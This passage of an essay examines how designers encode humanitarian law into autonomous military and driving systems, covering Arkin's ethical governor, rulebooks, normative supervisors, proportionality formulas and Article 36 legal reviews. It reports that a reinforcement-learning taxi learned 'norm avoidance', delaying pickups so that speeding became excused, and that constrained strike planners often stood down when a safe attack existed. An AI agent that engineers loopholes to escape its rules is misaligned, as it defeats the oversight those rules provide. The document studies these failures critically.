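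Bagci and colleagues then trained software to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. Crewed aircraft had to survive, land with enough fuel and stay out of airspace that the rules of engagement had closed. Only the airspace requirement resembles a legal rule. The researchers gave each method 8,000 practice missions across five scenarios and aimed for a violation rate of at most 5%.

Software trained on mission reward alone broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. Most of those violations were flights through closed airspace, which the reward did not account for. Two of the planners trained with an average cap had low overall violation rates, 3.4% and 3.9%, but reached 17.0% and 19.5% in a single scenario.

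The researchers' own method worked more like a veto. A risk model, trained on earlier missions, screened every possible plan, and the planner could choose only from those that passed. The method's measured violation rate did not exceed 3% in any scenario. Plans that passed the screen still failed in 16 of 3,000 missions flown with the recommended plan, because the risk model could only estimate what would happen.

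This planner earned an average reward of 0.574, compared with 0.686 for the one without limits. The difference came almost entirely from missions in which it didn't press the attack. Standing down was always available and never broke a limit, so it was easy to learn. In the two hardest scenarios, the constrained planners had perfect violation records but failed to press the attack in 23 of 30 cases, even though a safe and effective plan existed in both scenarios. Evaluations of a legal layer therefore need to measure how much of the mission the system completed as well as how often it broke a rule.

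### Arkin's ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) described an early veto mechanism for military systems. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it checks only lethal actions. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within set limits.

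Each rule in the governor has a logical condition, a plain-language description and a switch that turns it on or off. Rules from the law of war stay in a long-term store, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term store.

When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first checks whether a rule prohibits it. If one does, the governor blocks the attack and reports the rule, so that the software or a commander can plan again. If no rule prohibits the attack, the governor still blocks it unless another rule *requires* it. If the attack passes both checks, the governor then searches for a weapon and a release point that would limit the harm to civilians.

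The governor is stricter than IHL because it demands a positive requirement to attack, while IHL only permits attacks. This partly addresses Shany and Shereshevsky's worry about a weapon that uses force whenever the law allows, but it also gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the orders. In the demonstration, for example, one order stated that enemy convoys must be engaged.

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In the other, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, though the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

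These scenarios show that a separate component can stop or change an attack according to written rules, but not how often it would do so correctly, because Arkin and colleagues reported only two worked scenarios, with invented figures for the weapons. The simulation also gave the drone much of the information a real one would have to find out, including the location of protected sites and the military importance of the targets. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged "a major assumption" that machines could identify targets accurately and report how certain each identification was.

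They also assumed that the rules were right, but the cemetery rule contains an error. Its description prohibits attacks on cultural property, while its logical condition blocks an attack on any identified target *near* a cultural landmark. IHL protects the property and requires care around it, but does not make every soldier nearby immune from attack. The error is on the safe side, since holding fire was lawful, but a commander who read only the description would not expect it.

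A veto suits the drone's decision to fire better than it suits the minehunter's navigation. A drone that holds fire can usually continue its flight without breaching any duty. A minehunter in traffic has no equivalent way to refrain from acting, because continuing, turning and stopping all affect other ships. The rover's disruptor falls between the two, because holding fire is normally safe, but not when a resident is trapped near the bomb.

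### Rulebooks

Self-driving cars face the minehunter's problem all the time, and the main formal answer to it came from nuTonomy, a company that developed them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) introduced the *rulebook*, a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule is a function that scores an outcome zero if it complies and higher the worse the violation. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the energy of an impact on a human body.

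Rulebooks have no category for impossible situations, so if every outcome is bad, the car still has to choose the least bad one. The designer must therefore think about how to break each rule as well as how to keep it. When every rule has a definite rank, a rulebook becomes a lexicographic order. A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked, and then the software may be unable to compare two outcomes.

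Ranking rules puts the law above the mission only if the designer ranks them that way. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, getting past an obstacle outranks staying in lane, so the car does what most drivers would and crosses the lane marking instead of waiting behind a stationary vehicle. But a designer could use the same mechanism to put a military objective above a rule on protecting civilians, and the software would follow that ranking just as reliably.

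The rulebook in nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. A long priority order is also hard to compute. Halder and colleagues point out that, in general, no set of weights can reproduce a lexicographic order exactly. They therefore round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into one number, like digits. With three rules and levels from 0 to 9, a violation of 1 on the top rule counts as 100, which outweighs the worst possible result on the other two, 99. Ordinary software can then minimise this number, but the rounding loses differences smaller than one level.

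In everyday driving, the ranking may seldom have to resolve a conflict between rules. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares two ways of planning with five ranked rules, including collision avoidance, the speed limit and arriving on time. Both methods satisfied all five rules in most of the 150 scenarios, and they tied in 117. The ranking matters in the remaining cases, which are the most likely to lead to an investigation.

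Lercher and colleagues' work on collision rules includes a case of this kind. Three ships meet so that each must give way to one of the others and hold its course for the third. Their software's solution had all three ships turn right, so each broke its duty to hold its course. No ship could have held its course without doing worse at giving way. A veto on rule-breaking would have left all three without a permitted manoeuvre.

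### Normative supervisors

A *normative supervisor* is a component that works out what the rules require and passes the answer to an agent that learns by trial and error. In a 2021 design by Emery Neufeld and colleagues, the supervisor gave the agent a list of lawful actions to choose from, effectively vetoing all others. Alcaraz identifies two weaknesses. A lawful action can lead to an unavoidable violation later, as when a boat properly enters a narrow channel and then has no room to give way. And if the list is empty, the agent must pick an unlawful action without having learned anything about the legal consequences.

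Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the supervisor into training. At each step, the supervisor translates the situation and the rules into Defeasible Deontic Logic, which the Australian copyright coders also used. A theorem prover then determines whether the agent has broken a rule and should be punished. Avoiding punishment is a separate objective from the agent's task. Neufeld found that this worked whatever the size of the punishment, so the designer no longer has to guess the right size.

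Alcaraz's agent keeps two running estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations, and compares actions by violations first. Suppose a robot taxi sees a customer. Stopping in the road would bring a reward of 100 but break a rule, and driving to a nearby parking space at 70 km/h would bring 80 but break the speed limit. Driving there lawfully would bring 60 at 50 km/h or 40 at 30 km/h. The agent discards the two unlawful options and drives at 50 km/h. Because it estimates future violations, it can also accept a small breach now to avoid a worse one later.

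In a simulated town of 100 squares with three traffic rules, the trained taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking any of the rules. It lost two points because it couldn't predict when the time of day would change. The result is good, but the town was very small and the software always had correct information about which rules applied.

Ranking doesn't stop a system from creating the conditions that excuse it from a rule. In another version of the experiment, the rules excused speeding if the taxi was carrying a passenger in the evening, on the assumption that it was running late. When Alcaraz removed the cost of waiting for a passenger, the taxi learned to delay the pickup until evening so that it could speed lawfully. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. The taxi never broke a rule, so neither a lexicographic order nor a veto would have stopped it. A minehunter could similarly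 start a mine-clearing task to make other ships give way.

### Where values enter

Putting the law first often leaves several lawful options, so another criterion is needed to choose between them. In the taxi example, 30 and 50 km/h were equally lawful, and the choice depended on the company's interest in a quick pickup. Another owner might have given more weight to a smooth ride.

Lercher and colleagues measured how many options the law can leave open. In their three-ship encounter, they found 102 combinations of manoeuvres in which no ship could do better by legal standards by changing only its own course. When each ship also had the lower-ranked goal of reaching its destination by a short and quick route, 17 remained. They proved that goals ranked below the law in this way can remove lawful combinations but never add an unlawful one.

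That guarantee covers legality, but the remaining choice can still be unfair. Lercher and colleagues also ran tests in which one ship ignored the law and headed straight for its destination at full speed. In three out of four cases, an observer could identify the offender from public information. In the fourth, the ship happened to be required to hold its course, so its conduct was lawful and the others manoeuvred around it.

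When rules conflict and the law doesn't rank them, deciding which comes first also requires a value judgement. Censi and colleagues tested a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. It couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more time to brake. When the rulebook made avoiding collisions that were the car's fault more important than avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. This impact was faster, but the ranking protected the owner from blame.

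Censi and colleagues concluded that engineers shouldn't choose such priorities, and that those concerning safety and liability should be set by national or global regulations after public debate. Military rules of engagement could set the priorities for an armed force, though the public may never see those rules. The collision regulations don't supply the minehunter's scores of 3, 2 and 1, so the designer made a policy decision in choosing them, even though it looked like a technical detail.

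This fits Hunt and colleagues' remark that values can fill the gap where legal principles give no guidance. Values never override the law if a designer uses them only to choose between lawful options and to settle clashes that the law leaves open. But a person has to make those choices before the mission, or the system has to request a decision when one is needed.

### When the system isn't sure

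So far, we have assumed that the minehunter has correct information about which actions are unlawful. In practice, it has to infer this from sensor data, and a veto is only as reliable as the classification that triggers it.

Suppose an armed drone's controller proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 on civilians and 980 on combatants. A governor whose own recognition software correctly identifies 95% of civilians would block 19 of the attacks on civilians and allow one. If the software also mistakes 5% of the combatants for civilians, 49 of the governor's 68 vetoes would block lawful attacks, and operators might start to ignore the governor. Its log would record no violations, even for the attack on the civilian, because the software would have classified the target of every allowed attack as a combatant.

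This assumes that the governor and the controller make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same recognition software, the controller proposes an attack only after that software has classed the target as a combatant, and the governor then accepts the same classification, so all 20 attacks on civilians would go ahead. Arkin and colleagues' design could draw on outside intelligence as well as the drone's own sensors, but this would help only if the outside source had better information about the same people.

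Uncertainty affects the other designs differently. If the minehunter estimates a probability *p* that its shortcut would break the crossing rule, and the penalty is 5, the shortcut's expected score is 10 − 5*p*. This beats the 6 for giving way whenever *p* is below 0.8. A penalty large enough to prevent the shortcut when the facts are certain therefore allows it even when the estimated probability of a breach is 75%.

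A strict lexicographic order has the opposite fault. It would send the boat on an hour's detour to reduce the chance of a violation from 0.2% to 0.1%, even if that difference were only estimation error. Alcaraz therefore offers a version with a tolerance. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict order selects the first. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent treats the first two as equally lawful and chooses the second because its reward is higher. In a test with the tolerance set at one violation, Alcaraz's taxi drove over the pavement to save time.

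A tolerance lets the system accept some risk of breaking the law for the sake of the mission, which ranking the law first was meant to avoid. But it caps that risk at a stated limit, which a lawyer can examine and which doesn't change when someone raises the mission reward. Checking that a system stays within the limit takes many trials. Bagci and colleagues calculate that showing with 95% confidence that a plan violates a limit at most 5% of the time needs at least 59 trials without a violation. By the same arithmetic, a maximum violation rate of 0.1% would need about 3,000.

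## Encoding proportionality, where the law itself weighs harm against advantage

A veto held the minehunter to the crossing rule, whatever its mission rewarded, because that rule applies regardless of a voyage's purpose. Proportionality, however, requires weighing incidental harm against military advantage, which depends on what the commander is trying to achieve.

Suppose a designer scores harm and advantage, and the legal layer rejects any attack whose harm exceeds half its advantage. An attack with a harm of 5 and an advantage of 8 is rejected, because 5 divided by 8 is about 0.63. If headquarters decides that the objective matters twice as much, the advantage rises to 16, the ratio falls to about 0.31, and the same attack is allowed, even though the legal layer and the danger to civilians have not changed.

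Some of this effect follows from the law, which allows more incidental harm when the objective is more important. But the effect undermines one practical reason for a separate layer, which was to let engineers adjust the mission goals without changing the legal rules.

A designer can recover part of the separation by keeping the legal measure of advantage apart from the mission reward. IHL counts only advantage that is "concrete and direct". The military ethicist Zając (2023) quotes an ICRC commentary that limits such advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. Some scholars hold that, beyond these limits, advantage depends on the attacking commander's "subjective state of mind". Zając accepts that it depends on the commander's plan, but argues that, at least ethically, the commander's estimate must also be reasonable. In his view, a commander who badly overvalues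 a useless position can't use that mistake to justify the harm.

### Five tests and a dividing line

Few researchers have tried to write the proportionality rule out in full. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, started from NATO's procedure for planning attacks and extracted the legal tests that commanders apply during it. Their software would begin with a list of options, each combining a target with a means and method of attack. A filter would then remove options aimed directly at unlawful targets. They assume that this filter works, although they acknowledge that some classifications are very hard, such as whether someone is directly participating in hostilities.

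The software then predicts the possible results of each remaining option, scores them, and applies five tests:

- The option breaks no weapons treaty.
- No other option offers the same advantage with less harm to civilians. This represents Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, which covers a choice between objectives of similar value.
- The harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage.
- The option has the best available balance of advantage and harm, which represents the duty to minimise incidental harm.
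- The option meets the minimum levels that the commander has set as goals.

An option must pass all five tests. If several pass, the software ranks them by military advantage, and if none passes, it doesn't attack. The design is therefore a veto, but unusually, the last test is the mission goal, which Zurek and colleagues call a "legal test" like the other four.

They allow machine learning to do the perception and scoring that come before the tests, but the tests themselves have to be explicit logic, so that an investigator can see which one an option failed. They justify the looser standard for scoring partly by comparison with people, since a commander can usually explain why five deaths are better than ten, but not exactly how much weight each further death received.

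Both harm and advantage enter the tests as *values*, which an option can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. This is awkward for Hunt and colleagues' scheme, in which machines might share legal principles but not values. A machine can't apply proportionality until somebody has scored harm and advantage, so Hunt and colleagues' doubts about codifying values extend to part of the law.

Because nobody knows the results of an attack in advance, the software uses expected values. For an option *d* in a situation *s*, it multiplies the score of each possible result *r* by its probability and adds them up:

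$$ev(d) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid s, d)\, v(r)$$

If an option has a 90% chance of a harm of 1 and a 10% chance of a harm of 16, its expected harm across both results is 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. But the sum includes only results whose probability exceeds a threshold *t*, which represents a reasonable chance of happening. With *t* at 10%, the worse result is excluded and the expected harm falls to 0.9. Setting this technical parameter therefore determines which dangers to civilians count under the law.

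### Working through the formulas

The same three researchers had published an earlier version of the proportionality test. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, divided incidental harm (*IH*) by military advantage (*MA*) and allowed an option if the result was no higher than a limit *p*:

$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

As in the legal rule, more harm makes an option harder to justify and more advantage makes it easier. The coefficient *p* marks the point at which harm becomes excessive.

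The 2023 model replaces harm with the welfare of civilians, *Civ*, which it defines as inversely proportional to harm. An option now passes if:

$$ev_{MA} \le p \cdot ev_{Civ}$$

Suppose *p* is 1 and two options both have a civilian welfare of 10, so they cause equal harm. The option with an advantage of 8 passes, and the one with 12 fails. More advantage for the same harm has made an option unlawful, which is the reverse of the legal rule.

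Turning the inequality round doesn't fix it, because an option with less harm would then need more advantage to pass. If welfare equals some constant *k* divided by harm, the 2022 test becomes:

$$MA \times Civ \ge \frac{k}{p}$$

The two values have to be multiplied, not compared. The fault in the 2023 formula may be more than a misprint, because a test in a 2022 working paper by Zurek et al., *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law*, runs in the same direction. Vestner (2024) quotes the test in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*. Under it, harm is excessive if an attack promotes civilian values less than military advantage.

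The minimisation test has a different problem. In the 2023 model, it keeps an option *x* only if:

$$ev_{MA}(x) \times ev_{Civ}(x) \ge ev_{MA}(y) \times ev_{Civ}(y) \quad \text{for every option } y$$

The product is highest for the option with the most advantage per unit of harm, so only one option remains unless there is a tie. In an example with three options whose results are certain, welfare equals 10 divided by harm.

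| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Welfare | Advantage × welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 8 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 4 | 32 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 2 | 16 |

With the 2022 limit set at 0.5, A and B are proportionate and C isn't. Of A and B, only A passes the minimisation test. If the commander needs an advantage of at least 6, A fails the goal test, so none of the three passes all five tests.

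Zurek and colleagues interpret an empty list as meaning that no attack could both meet the goals and comply with IHL. But option B appears to do both, since it meets the goal, falls within the limit on harm, and causes less harm than the only other option that meets the goal. Kwik and colleagues' own account of the law also supports B. They write that several options can be proportionate, and that a commander may choose a more reasonable option if a precaution would sacrifice too much advantage. Their 2022 formula, however, selects only the option with the best ratio.

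In this example the error prevents an attack, so civilians don't suffer from it, but the same error can also expose them to more harm. If we add an option D with an advantage of 20 and a harm of 4, its product is 50 and it becomes the only option left, even though B would give the commander everything the mission requires with less harm. The ICRC treats feasible precautions and the ban on excessive harm as separate conditions, and incidental harm is lawful only if an attack meets both. A test based on the best ratio partly merges them, because it lets extra advantage compensate for harm that the attacker could have avoided.

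One repair would be to apply the commander's goal first and then choose the least harmful remaining option. With a goal of 6, this selects B. But a commander who raised the goal to 10 would leave only D. The goal would then determine which precautions count as feasible, so someone with legal authority would need to review the goal as well as the attack.

The 2023 model also gives almost no weight to a small chance of disaster, because it averages welfare instead of harm. The option with a 10% chance of a harm of 16 had an expected harm of 2.5, which corresponds to a welfare of 4. Averaging welfare gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.625, or about 9.1, which is the welfare of an option with a certain harm of only 1.1. If "inversely proportional" only means that welfare falls as harm rises, a linear scale would avoid this problem, but it would not correct the reversed proportionality test.

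### Scoring harm and advantage

All of these faults can be fixed. But Zurek and colleagues think scoring the options is harder than balancing harm against advantage, and they call the scoring the key technical and moral challenge.

Zurek and colleagues suggest two ways to automate the scoring of possible results. An engineer could write a formula that calculates a score from facts such as the weapon's characteristics and the number of civilians nearby, or people could label many possible results and train software to predict their scores. A commander could instead supply the scores. Zurek and colleagues point out that even the automated methods involve human judgement, because people write the formula or label the data. They leave open whether this indirect influence amounts to human control.

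The verdict can depend heavily on these scores. Option C failed the 2022 test with an advantage of 8, but it would pass with an advantage of 10, which would make its ratio exactly 0.5. An assessor who rates the objective slightly higher can therefore make a prohibited attack permissible, and no sensor reading would reveal the mistake.

The components of the score raise legal questions too. According to Vestner, the working paper's model of military advantage includes ground gained, disruption of enemy activities, protection of the attacker's own forces, lower enemy morale and the protection of civilians. Lower morale goes beyond the ICRC commentary's short list. An engineer who includes it raises the score of some attacks and so the amount of harm the system allows, perhaps without realising that lawyers might object.

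For experimental evidence, Zurek and colleagues cite a six-page conference paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), which presents a formal model and an experimental verification of it. They describe the paper as verifying "some of" the tests. Such an experiment can show whether software sorts options correctly once they have scores, but not whether the scores are right. In 2023 the researchers still listed an experiment on obtaining the scoring function as future work. Kwik and colleagues had proposed using statistics to check the perception and scoring, and formal and legal analysis to check the tests.

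Later work addressed the same problems. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) is a position paper about how to combine uncertainty with the scoring of harm and advantage. Kwik's *Risks to IHL Compliance* (June 2026) still listed translating IHL into concrete specifications as a difficulty for developers, many of whom lack legal expertise.

### What a fixed limit leaves out

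IHL sets no value for *p*. An attack is lawful if a reasonable commander, with the information available beforehand, could have judged the harm not to be excessive. According to Zurek and colleagues, a commander can defend an attack as proportionate by citing the anticipated advantage and the estimated harm. Two commanders with the same facts can therefore make opposite decisions and both comply.

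Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, argues that reasonable commanders will often weigh the same considerations differently, and that the law is designed to favour flexibility over consistency. Zając thinks that two answers can differ by a factor of ten and both be plausible when people compare things as unlike as lives and buildings.

Suppose reasonable commanders' limits are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. Option C has a ratio of 0.625, so 35% of the commanders would approve it. A force that set *p* at 0.5 for all its machines would never choose C, and one that set it at 0.8 would always allow it. Either limit could be defended in a single case, but over thousands of decisions the higher limit would replace a mixture of cautious and permissive commanders with the most permissive one.

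A designer could instead choose 0.3, so that the machine approved only attacks that every reasonable commander would approve. Zając reports a similar proposal from the legal scholar Adil Haque, who argues that soldiers ethically ought to refrain from any attack that isn't clearly proportionate. Under a strict limit, the force gives up some lawful attacks.

The value of *p* also depends on which legal standard it is drawn from. Additional Protocol I prohibits "excessive" harm, while the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage. An engineer who estimated *p* from criminal convictions would therefore encode the threshold for criminal liability, which permits more harm than the threshold for an unlawful attack.

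Some authors prefer a grid to a single coefficient. Zając describes one by the legal scholar J. D. Wright, which classes both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Substantial harm for a marginal advantage is clearly excessive, and marginal harm for a substantial advantage is clearly proportionate. When the two classes match, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in a counterinsurgency. The grid avoids false precision, but Zając points out that people then have to argue about what "moderate" means.

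A fixed limit also removes the step where a person asks whether the scores have missed something. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, warned in a policy note on AI systems that support targeting decisions that such tools could reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations" and sideline ethical and legal reasoning. The risk exists even if a commander makes the final decision, because the commander may start from the system's number.

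A fixed numerical limit on harm does remove one opportunity for bias, but only if the people who supply the scores are less partial than the commander it constrains. Zając notes that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of attacks they favour and to value their own troops above enemy civilians. A pilot with a preset limit may also shade the estimate so that a strike can go ahead, whereas software has no motive to do so.

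### Leaving the judgement to people

Zając proposes ways to use autonomous weapons without having them judge proportionality. He divides the test into three tasks that different people can do: estimating the harm, assessing the advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that software can estimate the harm, because predicting a weapon's effects is mostly physics and armed forces already use software for it. Deciding whether the harm is excessive requires an understanding of the world that he thinks no machine below human-level intelligence could have.

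Even the first task takes more than physics. If an attack cuts off a city's electricity, people may die because they can't call an ambulance. Zając insists that these deaths count as harm, though some lawyers disagree. He proposes that military staff give the weapon a list of essential infrastructure and restrictions on attacks near it. Someone still has to predict the effects of damage to each site.

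Zając's simplest method is to use the weapons only where there are no civilians. Proportionality arises only if civilians or civilian objects are close enough to be harmed and precautions can't remove the danger. Zając thinks most targets at sea, almost all in the air, and some in deserts and polar regions are therefore unproblematic. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objects that such a limited weapon would be pointlessly expensive. Zając replies that military planners want air and naval superiority most, and that the same machine could operate under human control elsewhere. However, the method depends on a judgment that no civilians are in the area, which can become false within hours if fishing crews or refugees arrive.

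In a second method, a commander assesses the advantage of striking a specific target beforehand and sets the greatest acceptable harm. The machine then only has to estimate the harm and compare it with that limit. Zając compares this to human pilots, who already carry out strikes under limits their superiors have set. How long the commander's judgement remains valid depends on the target. A railway line may be as important tomorrow as today, but a building could lose its military value within an hour.

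The delay between the commander's assessment and the attack is a serious problem for weapons that wait before striking. Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that such a weapon may strike hours or days after activation, possibly miles from where it started. Suppose a commander puts the advantage at 8 and, with a limit of 0.5 on the ratio of harm to advantage, allows a harm of up to 4. The enemy then moves on, and the advantage falls to 2. The machine estimates a harm of 3 and attacks because this is below 4, but the ratio is now 1.5, three times the limit.

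Zając answers that a pilot who is out of contact could make the same mistake. This is fair when the pilot cannot know that the situation has changed. But a pilot might see that the enemy has gone, and a machine that checks only harm would not act on the same evidence. Setting short time limits and requiring the machine to confirm its orders before it attacks both reduce this problem.

Under the most controversial method, commanders would set a limit every few days on how much civilian harm the destruction of one item of a given class of military equipment could justify in a particular area. Critics call this putting a "price tag" on the equipment. Zając restricts the method to conventional wars of attrition, in which destroying important equipment nearly always brings some advantage. He expects the machine to be more cautious than a person because it would ignore any additional advantage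 that the situation offered.

This doesn't hold for equipment that the enemy has abandoned or no longer works. Destroying it may bring very little advantage, so the preset figure would be too high, and Zając concedes that a machine may not recognise the difference. He would require commanders to account for such errors when deciding whether to use the weapon.

Critics object to the figures themselves. Marcus Wagner argues that nobody can determine the value of destroying a particular installation in advance. Zając accepts this for judgements made outside any particular war, but thinks commanders can often judge the value a few hours ahead, as they must for any weapon that takes time to arrive. Louise Doswald-Beck says it is impossible to state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając replies that people can still agree on extremes. He argues that most would consider a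 hundred civilian deaths excessive for a single piece of equipment, and would not consider one death excessive in most circumstances.

That reply supports the view that proportionality can be judged, but it doesn't provide the single figure a machine needs. The agreed extremes leave everything from 2 to 99 open. A figure at the bottom of that range would be the easiest to defend, and it would bring the third method close to the first.

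Amoroso's deeper concern is that price tags trivialise the decision by making it merely quantitative. Zając points to medicine, where experts write rules in advance for emergency triage and for distributing scarce vaccines, and few people think a local doctor's intuition would be better. The comparison shows that a formula can express careful moral thought. But a triage rule distributes help among people the health system exists to serve, while a price tag sets how many bystanders a force may kill, who have no say in it.

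The United States military used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior officer. The number was not meant to define what was lawful, but critics feared that commanders would treat it as an acceptable number of deaths. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine. A designer could still use a harm threshold, but only to trigger a human decision and never to approve an attack.

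### Whether encoding changes the law

Vestner argues more broadly that armed forces' use of AI to apply the law of targeting will change how that law works. Terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" are vague, partly because governments wanted to keep their freedom of action. AI systems need precise settings, so a government that adopts them has to decide what the terms mean in numbers. Vestner names two effects: the process becomes more mechanical ("mechanisation"), and the law leaves less to individual judgement ("objectivisation").

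For example, a force might decide that a target is no longer in doubt at 80% certainty. Vestner expects preset probabilities like this one to replace the standard of a reasonable commander acting in good faith. This could create a special set of rules for machines, but he thinks the numbers are more likely to spread to human decisions, because using the same definitions everywhere is simpler for an organisation. Allies would then share their settings, and common standards might follow.

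His evidence is stronger for harm than for excessiveness. Harm has become more quantified in practice, because military software already produces numerical estimates of civilian casualties. For "excessive", his main example is the working paper's computational model, which is a research proposal. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual still says that judging excessiveness "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis".

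Military advantage may also be an exception to the trend. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* observes that outsiders struggle to identify and quantify the advantage of an attack, because it often depends on how the commander interpreted the situation at the time. If a weapon's setting were precise but secret, the law would become more definite for the force that chose the number but no clearer to anyone else. Vestner himself notes that governments might avoid agreeing on common figures in order to keep their discretion.

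Vestner doesn't think that more calculation necessarily makes targeting less humane, since people can write concern for civilians into the rules. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* is more critical, arguing that legal thinking about proportionality already rests on cost-benefit analysis, so AI fits it easily and can gain acceptance as lawful for that reason. On this view, removing the software would leave much of the problem, because lawyers and commanders had begun to think this way before the software arrived.

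If Vestner is right about the spread to human decisions, whoever sets *p* for a machine will also influence how people judge commanders. An armed force that set *p* at 0.5 might ask an officer who approved an attack at 0.6 to explain the difference, although no treaty contains either number.

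## Testing a system's compliance before it is used

A finished system may not behave as lawyers and engineers intended, even if they chose the numbers in its legal layer carefully, so somebody has to test it. Governments have a similar treaty duty for weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a government that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this examination a *legal review*.

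Suppose an army wants to buy a planning assistant built on a language model. The software would read intelligence reports and recommend targets, and an officer would accept or reject each recommendation.

### What a legal review decides

Article 36 doesn't specify who should conduct the review. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a government can use a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. The reviewer needs to know all the international law that binds the state and understand the technology well enough to interpret test results. Buchan doubts that commanders could review complex AI in the field, because they often couldn't consult the right engineers.

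The planning assistant doesn't fire anything, but Buchan would still require a review, because a "means of warfare" includes non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. He puts Israel's Lavender system in this category. It reportedly marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, which human analysts then check. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside the category. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review the planning assistant at all.

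The review covers legality, not efficiency, cost or ethics. It considers the normal or expected use of the system, not every possible misuse. A government that buys a system must also carry out its own review, and can't rely on the seller's assurances or on another government's conclusion.

A review can approve a system for use only under certain conditions. Buchan imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist for using the vehicle only where it performs well. Some of these conditions, such as speed, would suit a legal layer because the vehicle can measure them itself.

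More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) points out that military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. National reviews are therefore the main way for a government to show that its systems are lawful. But governments usually keep the reviews secret, so outsiders learn little from them.

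In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) found that the UK Ministry of Defence had issued detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI but "remarkably little" on its legal aspects.

### When a system needs another review

The supplier of the planning assistant might update its model every few months. Buchan argues that a materially changed system counts as "new" and so needs another review. Modifying defensive cyber software so that it can pursue attackers into their own networks is a material change, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not. A new review is also necessary when the state's legal obligations change.

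UK policy is similar, and requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including time in service. Buchan doesn't think Article 36 requires continuous review.

The two approaches may differ less than they seem to when a system learns or is updated often. An update can change a model's behaviour without changing its purpose or appearance, so someone has to test the new version to learn whether the change was material. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on the example of cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance on when a learning system should be reviewed again.

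Lawyers disagree about whether Article 1 of each Geneva Convention, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, fills the gap. Opinio Juris argues that it is a more natural basis for reviewing systems that change in service, because it isn't limited to new weapons or to the period before use. Buchan agrees that it requires a review before a weapon enters service, but considers it narrower than Article 36 in other ways, because it doesn't cover the earlier stages of study and development and concerns only IHL.

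The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* also expects states to adapt their usual procedures to AI. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* proposes that armed forces consider legality at every stage of a system's life, as well as in the formal review.

Repeating a review helps only if the tests can reveal the problem. Buchan lists several reasons why they might not. Developers can't always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly luck. The training data may not resemble the conditions where the force will use the system, and a system that keeps learning may develop new behaviour. An enemy could alter a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport. If engineers can't resolve these doubts, a reviewer may limit the system to defensive use or predictable surroundings, require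 direct human control, or reject it.

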